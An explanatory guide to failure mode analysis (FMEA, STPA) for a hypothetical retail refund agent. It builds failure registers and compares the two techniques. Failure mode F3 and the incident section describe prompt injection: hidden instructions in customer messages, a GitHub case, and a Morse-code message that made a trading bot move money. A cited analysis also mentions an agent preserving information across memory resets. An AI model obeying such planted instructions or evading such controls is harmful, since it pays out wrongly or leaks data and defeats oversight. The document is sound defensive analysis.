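# Failure mode analysis for deployed AI systems using risk frameworks

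## What failure mode analysis is and what it produces

Failure mode analysis is a method for working out how a system can fail, ideally before it does. The analyst lists the ways the system could fall short of what it should do, identifies the cause and consequences of each, and ranks them by how much they need attention. Engineers developed the method for military hardware in the mid-twentieth century. It has since spread to car making, hospitals and AI systems.

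An AI system here means a model together with its instructions, data, tools and software, and the people who operate and use it, as it actually runs. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal.

The example here is a hypothetical retailer whose AI agent handles 10,000 refund cases a day. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, checks the refund policy, looks up the order, and then either pays a refund through a payments tool or declines. The tool accepts refunds of up to $200, and staff handle anything larger.

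### The basic terms, in one wrong refund

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $140 coat. The policy allows returns within 30 days, but a later clause excludes final-sale items, and the coat was one. The agent refunds her anyway.

A **failure mode** is a specific way in which a system does not perform a function as required. In this example, the failure mode is "the agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow". Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* similarly defines a failure mode as an unmet functional requirement. By that definition, a requirement must be stated before anything counts as a failure. If the retailer had no final-sale clause, the same payment would be correct.

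The **mechanism** is the causal process that produces the failure mode. Here, the agent's policy search returned the passage about 30 days but left out the clause about final sales, so the model based its decision on only part of the policy. The same failure mode could also occur if the order lookup returned the wrong order, or if a customer wrote a message that passed for an instruction from the retailer. Repairing the search would prevent neither of these, which is why it is useful to record mode and mechanism separately. The literature does not consistently separate the two. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure mode as the mechanism of failure, whereas the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines the manner in which an observer sees the failure separately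 from its cause.

The **effect** is what follows from the failure mode, for the system and for the people it affects. The military standard divides effects by level, which also works well for AI systems. The local effect is that the agent wrongly issues a payment order. At the next level, $140 leaves the retailer's account. The end effect is that the retailer loses the money and, if it later tries to recover it, the customer gets an unexpected bill.

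A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. For example, the payments tool pays any refund up to $200 without checking whether the item qualifies. This hazard is present even in the thousands of cases that the agent decides correctly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any source of risk. The narrower sense is more useful to people running a system, because they can change the system's state.

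Finally, a **safeguard** is a measure that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its effect. The $200 ceiling limits the effect. A rule in the payments tool that blocks refunds on final-sale items would prevent this failure mode whatever the mechanism, provided the order record is right. Staff who review a sample of the previous day's refunds might detect it, but only after the money has gone. Haugen and Rausand distinguish evident failures from hidden ones, and give the example of a standby pump whose failure to start goes unnoticed until someone needs it. A wrongly declined refund is fairly evident, since the customer is likely to complain, but a wrongly paid one is hidden, because the only person outside the company who knows about it is the customer, who gained $140 and is unlikely to report it.

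### Where the method comes from

The best-known form of the method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst takes each function or process step and asks how it can fail. Barsalou (2024) points out in *75 Years of FMEAs* that published accounts disagree about who invented it and when. Haugen and Rausand trace it to a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949. *Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* instead credits reliability engineers who studied malfunctions of military systems in the late 1950s. The Reliability Analysis Center, a US defense information centre, credits NASA in its 1993 guide, *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*. If the 1949 date is right, NASA cannot have invented the method, because it did not exist until 1958. The late-1950s date may reflect when the practice became common.

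Carmakers came next, or at least their early use is the best documented. Ford and Toyota were both using FMEA before 1977, according to Barsalou. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors later wrote a joint manual, which an industry association released in 1993. *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995) describes how a common standard then replaced it. The current edition of that standard, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), covers both product design and manufacturing.

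Medicine followed in the early 2000s, when the US Veterans Administration's patient safety centre began using a version with scoring and decision steps adapted to health care. Goodrum and Varkey (2017), in *Prevention is better*, argue that hospitals still use the method too little and mostly study errors after someone has been harmed. Their main example is a hospital that changed how its staff give intravenous potassium chloride, a drug for which an accidental overdose can cause serious harm. The hospital ran the FMEA before the new policy took effect. This timing distinguishes FMEA from root cause analysis, which works back from an accident.

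Several variants of FMEA have developed. A design FMEA examines how the system itself could fail, such as how the refund agent's policy search or payments tool could fail given how engineers built it. A process FMEA examines the steps of an activity, so it would follow a refund from the customer's first message to the money's arrival, including the point where the agent hands a case to staff. For a company that rents its model from a supplier, a process FMEA is usually more productive, because the company can change its own steps and permissions but not the model's internals.

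FMECA adds criticality to FMEA. Criticality combines how bad a failure mode's consequences are with how often it occurs, and analysts use it to rank the failure modes. Haugen and Rausand observe that people now use FMEA and FMECA almost interchangeably, and most analyses called FMEA today include some ranking. The Reliability Analysis Center cautioned that the ranking numbers indicate only relative severity because analysts arrive at them subjectively.

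### What changes with an AI system

The 1980 military standard excludes software from its scope. Engineers have since applied FMEA to software, but the exclusion reflects a difficulty. Haugen and Rausand's examples of failure mechanisms are corrosion, erosion and fatigue, in which a part deteriorates until it no longer does its job. No part deteriorated in the case of the coat. The search returned a relevant passage, the model applied it correctly, and the payments tool executed a valid order below its limit. An engineer who tested the three separately might well have passed all of them.

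AI systems also vary from one run to the next. A language model typically produces text by drawing each small piece at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same message can get the right decision once and the wrong one the next time. Suppose the refund agent mishandles a certain kind of message once in 200 tries. A single test of that message will pass 99.5% of the time, and even 50 independent tests will all pass about 78% of the time (0.995 to the power of 50). Yet if 400 customers a day send messages of that kind, about two a day will get a wrong decision. Analysts used to hardware have to adjust to measuring a failure rate, because one successful test is very little evidence that the system is reliable.

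The specification is also incomplete, in two ways. First, developers have no full blueprint of the model. Touzet and colleagues describe current models as "grown" from data and computing power, with an internal structure produced by an optimisation procedure rather than an engineer's drawing. The analyst therefore cannot read the failure modes off a list of components, as one can with a pump. Second, the requirements for the system's behaviour are incomplete. A refund policy of a few pages will not cover a coat that was a gift, or one that arrived late because of the retailer's own courier, and customers will bring the agent such cases daily. Since a failure mode is an unmet requirement, the analyst has to get someone at the retailer to decide these cases before anyone can say whether the agent got them wrong. These decisions may be the most useful by-product of the analysis.

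Model updates are the remaining difference, and perhaps the least familiar. Pumps in a fleet wear out one at a time, but all 10,000 of the refund agent's daily cases go through the same model, so a new version from the supplier can change how the agent handles every case overnight. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 0.1% of its cases, which makes 10 wrong payments a day, worth at most $2,000. If an update raises the share to 2%, the retailer faces 200 wrong payments a day, worth up to $40,000, even though it changed nothing itself.

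A shared model also makes one of FMEA's classic assumptions less reliable. Under the military standard, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, and considers a second mainly where the first would go undetected. If the retailer uses the same model to pay refunds and to check them, a message that causes a wrong refund may well also cause the check to miss it. The two failures then occur together, and an analysis that considers them one at a time will overestimate how well the check works.

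### Techniques, management frameworks and taxonomies

People who work on AI risk use the word "framework" for quite different things, so a company can adopt one kind while believing it has adopted another.

FMEA and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are both analysis techniques. In STPA, the analyst looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between parts that may each work as designed. Of the available options, only techniques like these produce findings about one particular system. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, warns that the result is only as good as the team's expertise, and that FMEA tends to overlook complex failures at the level of the whole system. STPA is better suited to those failures, but as Rismani and colleagues explain, it leaves out likelihood, so it doesn't rank them by itself. Their own study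 gives limited support for using both techniques. They interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies and concluded that the techniques could bring useful structure to work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but fit poorly with the pace of the industry. The practitioners were giving first reactions to how they might use the techniques, so the study is weak evidence about how many failures the techniques would actually find. No technique determines how much risk the retailer should accept.

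That decision belongs to management, and management frameworks help organise it. The most relevant here is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary framework built around the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI RMF calls on organisations to set out why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting will matter. The international standard ISO 31000 serves a similar purpose for all kinds of risk. Such frameworks provide responsibilities, a sequence of activities and a common language for auditors, but they don't provide the failure modes themselves. The retailer could document the agent's purpose, appoint an owner and schedule quarterly reviews without anyone noticing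 that the policy search skips the final-sale clause.

Lastly, a taxonomy is a published classification of failures, harms or attacks. Ziosi and colleagues report a growing number of them, some broad and some confined to a single context such as chatbots or deepfakes. A good taxonomy helps a team find problems it would not have thought of and gives different teams a shared name for the same problem. But it is not evidence of which failures can or cannot happen in the refund agent, or how often. Copying a taxonomy into a register is probably the easiest way to produce a document that looks thorough but has little to do with the system.

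### The failure register and the order of work

The main product of the analysis is a table, the failure register, with one row for each failure mode. The refund agent's register starts out like this:

| No. | Function | Failure mode | Mechanism | Effect | Safeguards | Evidence | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Framework references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | | | | | | |
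| 2 | | | | | | | | | | |

Most of these columns would be familiar to a reliability engineer. Haugen and Rausand's worksheet has twelve, including the function, the failure mode, its cause or mechanism, its effects, its rate and its severity. Two columns are additions for AI systems. "Evidence" records whether the belief that a failure mode is real rests on a logged case, a test, a published study or only the team's judgement. Readers of the register need to know which rows rest on data, because someone analysing an agent can seldom look up how it usually fails, as hardware engineers often can for a component. "Framework references" links a row to the relevant part of the NIST AI RMF or to a taxonomy's category, so that an auditor can find it. If a failure mode has several mechanisms, each gets its own row, because the safeguards and scores may differ.

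The team works through the table roughly from left to right, sometimes returning to earlier columns. It lists the agent's functions and derives candidate failure modes from them, then adds candidates from past incidents, the agent's own logs and taxonomies. It traces each candidate to one or more mechanisms and links it to the frameworks the retailer has to follow. It weighs the evidence, including published research on similar systems, before scoring severity, occurrence and detection, which some teams multiply into a single risk priority number. The scores help the team choose a few failure modes for detailed study. After that, it has to check the analysis and repeat parts of it whenever the model, the policy or the tools change.

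A full register can still be useless. In the foreword to its 1980 standard, the Department of Defense conceded that probably the greatest criticism of the method was how little it had improved designs, and it blamed analyses done too late or in isolation from the designers. Analysis of a system already in use is late by definition, but the retailer can still change the agent's instructions, permissions, spending limit and the checks around it, so the people who control those need to be on the team. The standard also required analysts to record either that each recommended action had been carried out or why it hadn't. They also had to list everything they had left out of the analysis and explain each omission. Both requirements are easy to adopt for the refund agent, and they help an outside reader quickly judge whether the analysis led to anything.

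## Deriving failure modes from the system's design

Analysts can find many failure modes before anyone reads a log or runs a test. They describe what the system has to do and how its parts pass work to each other, then ask how each piece could go wrong.

### Boundary, functions and requirements

The boundary separates what the team will analyse from what it takes as given. For the refund agent, a sensible boundary includes the written instructions, the rented model, the policy search, the order lookup, the payments tool, the staff who handle larger refunds and the customers who write in. The supplier's training of the model and the banks' payment network are outside it, because the retailer can change neither. Both can still affect the agent, for example when the supplier releases a new model version or a bank is slow to confirm a payment.

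What the team finds depends heavily on where it draws the system's boundary. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image product at three scopes: the preparation of the training data, the combination of the model with filters on its input and output, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product. At the filmmaker's scope, they noted that an artist might be unable to write prompts in her own language. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) drew a much wider boundary to study an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The system was the whole company, including the people who audit the agent's work and those who can shut it down, and only the internet lay outside. If the retailer drew its boundary around the model alone, it would miss a refund paid twice, because that failure arises between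 the model and the payments tool.

Inside the boundary, the team lists the functions and writes a requirement for each. A requirement is useful if someone can describe a case that breaks it. "Handles refunds fairly" fails this test, since two colleagues could look at the same refund and disagree about whether it was fair. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make a requirement more precise, using an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change them and send email. At first, the agent is required to "promptly notify" everyone attending a changed event. The stricter version requires that one email to each attendee directly follow every change. A program can check this from a log of tool calls, without deciding what "promptly" means. However, an agent that changes a meeting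 twice and then sends a single email now breaks the rule, even if the attendees would prefer one email.

For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

| Function | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the message | Nothing in a customer's message changes the agent's rules, limits or permissions. |
| Search the policy | The search returns every clause that bears on the item, the date and the customer's reason. |
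| Find the order | The agent opens the order that the message concerns, and it belongs to the person writing. If more than one order fits, the agent asks. |
| Decide | The agent approves a refund only if the current policy allows it, declines only if the policy rules it out, and hands anything else to staff. |
| Pay | Each approved refund leads to exactly one payment, of the approved amount, within 24 hours. |
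| Reply | Every rule that the agent states to a customer appears in the current policy. |

Some entries in the right-hand column are the retailer's own decisions, such as the 24-hour limit and the rule that the agent must ask when two orders fit. That rule will annoy some customers.

### What a company can analyse without seeing inside the model

The retailer rents its model, so it can't inspect the training data or the internal workings. But it can see the instructions, the passages that the policy search returns, each tool call and its response, and the reply to the customer. It also decides which tools the agent may use and with what limits. All six requirements concern things the retailer can observe, so it can still write them and check whether the agent meets them.

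Rismani and colleagues worked under a similar restriction. They had no details of the model but still listed more than 50 potential failures and hazards. A long list doesn't prove that the entries are real, but it shows that an outsider can find many possible problems to investigate. Without details of the model, the retailer can't predict errors from its construction. The retailer can note that the agent might state a rule the policy does not contain, but it needs tests and records to learn how often this happens and with which kinds of message.

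Full access would not answer every question either. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard, because the hazard depends on what surrounds the AI. The coat refund in the previous section is an example, since the model correctly applied the passage it had.

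The retailer can list what it doesn't know in the analysis as questions for the supplier. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) did this systematically when it analysed a typical AI company from public documents. Where the documents lacked information, it recorded what the company would have to disclose for the analysis to continue. The retailer's questions would be more modest, such as whether the supplier will announce new model versions in advance, whether the retailer can stay on the old version while it runs tests, and how long a request can take before the connection closes. If the supplier doesn't answer, the team writes down its assumption so that later readers can see what the analysis depends on.

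### FMEA, one function at a time

With the functions listed, FMEA follows a fixed order. For each function, the analyst:

1. lists the ways it can fail
2. describes the effect of each failure and rates its severity
3. identifies the cause and rates how often it is likely to occur
4. notes the existing controls and rates how likely they are to detect the failure
5. multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number and recommends action where the number is high

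Most of the difficulty is in the first step, because a team that only brainstorms tends to list the failures it already worries about. Standard questions help. For each function, the analyst asks what would happen if the system did not do it, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time, or did it when it should not.

Prompts like these come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers developed for chemical plants. A HAZOP team takes one section of the plant and states what should happen there, such as cooling water flowing through a pipe at a certain rate. It then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to that intention. Each combination gives a deviation, such as no flow or reverse flow, and the team looks for its causes and consequences. Rismani and colleagues used a similar set in their FMEAs: total loss of each function, partial performance, excessive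 performance and unintended behaviour.

Here are the answers for half of the refund agent's functions:

| Function | Not done | Done wrongly | Done at the wrong time | Done when it should not be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | Finds nothing and declines a valid claim | Opens a different order by the same customer | Opens the order before a cancellation reaches the record | Opens another customer's order |
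| Pay | Approves the refund but sends no money | Pays the wrong amount | Pays before staff finish a fraud check | Pays a refund that it has already paid |
| Reply | Sends no answer | States a rule that the policy does not contain | Says the money has gone before it has | Gives order details to someone other than the customer |

Some cells will have no plausible failure mode. Writing "no credible failure" in them lets a reviewer distinguish them from cells that nobody considered.

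Two of the cells give the first entries for the register. **F1** is that the agent invents a refund policy. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a coat after 45 days, and the agent replies that loyalty scheme members have 60, although the retailer has no loyalty scheme. The immediate effect is a false promise in writing. If the customer sends the coat back because of it, the retailer has to either honour a rule it never made or refuse a customer who relied on the agent's answer. This can do damage even if the agent never uses the payments tool, so a team that looked only at payments would miss it.

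In **F2**, the agent refunds the wrong order. A customer buys two coats in the same month, for $140 and $180, and returns the cheaper one, but the agent refunds the other. She receives $40 too much. The retailer's records now show a refund on the coat she kept and none on the coat she returned, so a second claim for the returned coat would look valid. The mistaken refund would pass most simple checks, since the order is hers and the amount is below $200.

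Carlucci and colleagues observe that HAZOP assumes a process with a clear design intent and makes no allowance for an adversary. This is a weakness for any system that handles money, because some customers would gain from a wrong refund. In addition to using HAZOP's prompts, the team therefore needs to ask who would benefit if each function failed, and what they could send to make it fail. Published taxonomies of attacks are useful prompts for this.

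### FMEA applied to a machine-learning pipeline

An FMEA can also cover the process by which developers build a model. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), divide that process into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it and analyse feedback. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks. They apply the car industry's process FMEA to each step and supply a template with failure modes, causes and recommended practices already filled in. One row, from the preprocessing step, reads:

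| Pipeline step | Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Current best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocess data | Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases | Standardise data cleaning procedures |

The template also has the usual columns for severity, occurrence, detection and the owner of each action, which the team using it fills in.

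Schmitt and colleagues list poor handling of missing values as a failure when they describe the preprocessing step, but as the cause of a failure in the template. Neither is wrong, because whether it counts as a failure or a cause depends on how finely the analyst has divided the functions. In the retailer's register, an entry is a failure mode if it breaks one of the listed requirements.

The ready-made entries save time but need checking. For the risk that developers choose the wrong algorithm, the suggested remedy is to automate the tuning of its settings, which can improve its performance but won't replace it with a better one. For inadequate feature engineering (the work of turning raw data into useful inputs), the remedy is to document every transformation, which would help someone find the mistake later but wouldn't prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues say a worked proof of concept is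 still to come, so there is no evidence yet that teams who use the template build safer models.

The retailer's supplier carries out most of the eleven steps, but the retailer does part of the deployment, validation and feedback. The template's entries for those three steps are therefore relevant: no way to return to an earlier version, test cases that don't resemble real ones, and no feedback to show that performance has drifted. The entries on data can also be adapted to the policy search. Schmitt and colleagues warn that slow ingestion can leave a model training on outdated information. Similarly, a slow update to the search could leave the refund agent applying last month's policy.

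### STPA in four steps

Leveson, who developed STPA, explains in *STPA Primer* (2013) that the method is based on systems theory, whereas traditional hazard analysis is based on reliability theory. An analyst using STPA therefore starts by asking how the people and programs in charge of a process could lose control of it, rather than which part might break.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst begins with outcomes that the people affected would not accept. Doshi and colleagues list everyone with a stake in the calendar agent, write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting as it should and no tool malfunctions, but the agent's email to colleagues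 discloses details of the appointment.

For the refund agent, the losses include money paid in error, customers not receiving money they are owed, and private data reaching the wrong people. The next step is to identify hazards, which are system states that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that the agent's information about what it has paid differs from what the payments tool has paid. The system could be in this state for hours before any loss occurred, which gives the retailer time to notice and correct it.

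**Control structure.** The next step is to diagram who controls what. The beginners' exercise in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) has participants look for the controlled process, the controller, the control actions that go from controller to process, and the feedback that comes back. In the refund agent's diagram, the retailer's policy team controls the agent through instructions, and the agent controls the payments tool through payment orders. The tool returns a confirmation or an error to the agent, and staff see a sample of the previous day's refunds. The agent is both a controller and a controlled process, which Barrett and colleagues consider typical of AI in larger systems.

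In the diagram, customers supply information but have no authority over the agent. But the model receives both the customer's message and the retailer's instructions as text, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will keep them apart. This gives **F3**, in which the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message. The message might complain about a late parcel and then, far below the signature, include a fake internal notice saying that staff have approved the claim and the agent should skip the policy check. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents.

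The previous section gave a message of this kind as one possible mechanism behind a wrongly paid refund. It has its own row here because it breaks a separate requirement and could have other effects, such as making the agent disclose another customer's address.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the agent's payment order, they give:

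| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent orders no payment for an approved refund. |
| Provided, and causes a hazard | The agent orders a payment for a refund that the tool has already paid. |
| Wrong time or order | The agent orders a payment before the order lookup has finished. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, since a payment order is a single event. |

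These closely resemble the FMEA prompts and produce similar answers for a simple action. The difference is clearer when two permitted actions combine. In the AI company that Mylius analysed, a program resets the agent's memory so that the agent can't carry knowledge from one task to the next. The agent also has file storage, which it needs for its work. Mylius lists using those files to preserve information across resets as an unsafe control action. An analyst who examined the storage and the reset separately could easily find no problem with either.

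**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. Google uses four standard scenarios for this. USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems, published Google's account of them in December 2024, in an article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss. For the double payment, they work out as follows:

- The controller behaves incorrectly: the agent receives the confirmation but orders the payment again.
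- The controller gets wrong feedback or none: the tool pays, but its confirmation doesn't reach the agent in time, so the agent assumes that the payment failed and orders it again.
- The action never reaches the process: the tool doesn't receive the order. This can't cause a double payment by itself, but it looks the same to the agent as a lost confirmation.
- The process behaves incorrectly: the tool receives one order and pays it twice.

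The lost confirmation leads to **F4**, in which the agent pays twice after a timeout. Each part works correctly, since retrying after an error is sensible and the tool has received two valid orders.

Google's engineers have found that designers tend to understand the path of commands better than the path of feedback. The USENIX article describes a program that reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and calculated a reduced quota from it. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice of the pending cut. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

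Another Google example is closer to F4. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of The Prodcast, Google's podcast on running large services, Klein describes a design for putting road closures on Google Maps. The program would compare the latest list of closures with the previous list and add whatever was new. If a request to add a closure failed, the next comparison would find nothing new, and the closure would never appear. The retailer could create a similar problem if it prevented F4 by forbidding the agent to repeat a payment order, because customers whose first order had failed would go unpaid. The agent needs a way to check what the tool has already paid for a given refund, or the tool needs to detect and refuse repeated orders.

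The register now has four rows. The last column lists the safeguards that the retailer already has:

| No. | Function | Failure mode | Effect | Existing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Reply | Invents a refund policy | The customer relies on a false promise | None. The $200 ceiling does not apply to words. |
| F2 | Find the order | Refunds the wrong order | Wrong amount paid, and the right order is still open to a claim | The ceiling limits the amount. Sample review helps only if staff compare the order with the message. |
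| F3 | Read the message | Obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message | Wrong payment, or disclosure of private data | The ceiling limits each payment, but nothing limits disclosure. |
| F4 | Pay | Pays twice after a timeout | The retailer pays double | The ceiling applies to each payment separately, so two payments of $140 both pass. |

### What each technique found on the same product

Rismani and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the two techniques on a generative AI product, with one FMEA and one STPA for each of their three scopes. To learn how people built and used such products, they held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight researchers, engineers and managers who had worked on text-to-image models. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three colleagues commented on the drafts.

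| Scope | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but the match means little because the lists for the last two scopes were acknowledged to be incomplete, and the STPA for the first scope covered only four of the six control actions in the diagram.

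Both techniques revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often originate in marginalised groups, so the product might not recognise the language of artists from those groups. FMEA was particularly thorough on step-by-step processes. It produced three to five failure modes for each of six data-filtering steps, and 12 of the 22 had clear social or ethical implications.

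STPA also found problems between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical standards gives its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. In another, the product team never sees the results from the filter on finished images, so it can't use them to correct the model. The FMEA of the training data missed the late requirements because its list of steps contained only filtering operations. The omission may be due as much to the list as to the technique, since an analyst who had included "agree the requirements" as a step could have found the delay with an ordinary "done at the wrong time" prompt.

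Another reason for caution is that the same person led all six analyses using the same material, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the next. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They also compared their findings with published literature rather than with failures that later occurred, so the study can't show which technique gives better warnings.

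It still makes sense to use both FMEA and STPA for the refund agent, because they require different knowledge. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who know a particular process well can do the FMEA, while STPA needs someone with a view of the whole system. They also suggest starting STPA earlier, since changing how parts interact is often harder than changing a single part. The retailer's engineers could go through the functions one by one, and someone who knows both the agent and the refunds department could focus on the handoffs.

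### What it costs

Most of the available figures on how much work STPA takes for software come from Google. Mylius reports on the company's pilot study, which Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in one of Google's services. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it earlier. That is an impressive result for that much work, although it relies on Google's own judgement, in hindsight, of what its engineers would have fixed.

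Later estimates of the effort are lower. The USENIX article reports that each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time and that Google has found hundreds of scenarios this way. The session on road closures took an hour and a half and exposed about three gaps in a design that everyone involved had been ready to approve. MIT PSAS's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a set of slides from a safety-engineering group at MIT, describes a light analysis of a training programme on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. The slides describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

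These figures don't include the time it takes to learn the technique. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people how much detail to include in a control structure, even though a typical one for a Google system has only 10 to 15 boxes. About half of those who registered for a three-day course on the whole technique attended, and most of them enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. A retailer would probably do better to hire an experienced facilitator for a few sessions than to train its own staff.

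All of these accounts come from people who teach or promote STPA, and none compares it with another technique on the same system. Google has also adapted STPA. Snover explains on The Prodcast that the original approach requires designers to deal with every scenario, which suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers but doesn't work for commercial software. Klein's team ranks scenarios by how many ways they can occur and, above all, by how much they would cost to prevent. The retailer can't fix everything either, so it would have to do something similar.

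### Drafts by language models

Going through every function and control action with the same four prompts is tedious, so it suits a language model. Mylius suggested in 2025 that a systematic technique would let models do more of the analysis and leave less for experts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for STPA. The model drafts the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The program then creates a slot for each type of unsafe action for every control action, and the model has to either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This ensures that every control action in the control structure is checked against every type, but any control action the model left out of that structure gets no slots.

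With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, all of which somebody still has to read. Tetteh and colleagues say such drafts typically cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, and include constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". They wrote 21 rules to counter these and similar faults. On 20 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference.

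The choice of model mattered too. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design to see how many of their rules it would recover. A pair of leading models recovered 18 of the 21, and a weaker pair recovered 12. Of a further eight rules, about matters such as keeping records of each run, the leading pair recovered all eight and the weaker pair three. A program counted the rules by searching for particular patterns of words, so these numbers show that a topic came up, but not that the analysis of it was sound. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparent jump in coverage from an early experiment disappeared when they repeated it under fixed conditions.

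These results don't show whether a model's draft includes the failures that an experienced analyst would find, or those that later happen. The retailer can reasonably have a model fill in the 24 cells of its FMEA grid and propose unsafe control actions, as long as its own staff decide which entries to keep, because they may know things that the model doesn't. For example, if the documentation omits that the payments tool will accept a second order for the same refund, a model working from it can only guess at F4, while the engineer who maintains the tool can quickly confirm it.

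## Finding failure modes in incidents, traces and published taxonomies

A team working from the design finds only the failures that somebody thinks to ask about. Records of past failures can reveal some of the others. Four kinds of record are useful to the retailer: public databases of AI incidents, the agent's own logs, bug reports from developers of similar systems, and research papers. A failure enters any of these only if somebody notices it and has a reason to write it down, so every kind of record overrepresents some failures and underrepresents others. Taxonomies built from these records have the same bias.

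### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects news reports and other public documents about harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. To judge whether the system's part was important, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. They file a danger that has not yet led to an event as an "issue". A new event counts as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Editors add further news coverage and lawsuit documents about an event to its existing entry.

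The editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true, so an entry establishes little more than that somebody reported a failure. They usually leave out a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it, and cases where a built-in safeguard worked. In the guide's example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near harm, but a robot that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually isn't. Leaving out these safeguard cases makes sense for a record of harm, but it deprives failure analysis of good evidence that the failure mode exists and that something catches it.

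The retailer will therefore find few failures of the size it deals with every day, since newspapers won't report a $140 refund on a final-sale coat. The database does include more dramatic failures of similar systems. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, and puts 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, somebody reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of well-known Instagram accounts.

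In F3, the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message. The Morse code case adds that a filter for suspicious English phrases would miss an encoded instruction. The Instagram case gives the retailer a reason to check whether a stranger could persuade the refund agent that he is the customer. The design analysis had listed "opens another customer's order" only as a mistake the agent might make.

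Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as a measure of how common a problem is. About a tenth of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. Totals also depend on the method of collection. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a rival service, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that draws on news articles from many outlets and includes hazards as well as incidents. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database had only reached number 1618 by the end of July. Readers can examine the bias more closely in the AI Incident Database's charts of how long incidents take to reach the press and which outlets report them.

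### The agent's own logs and traces

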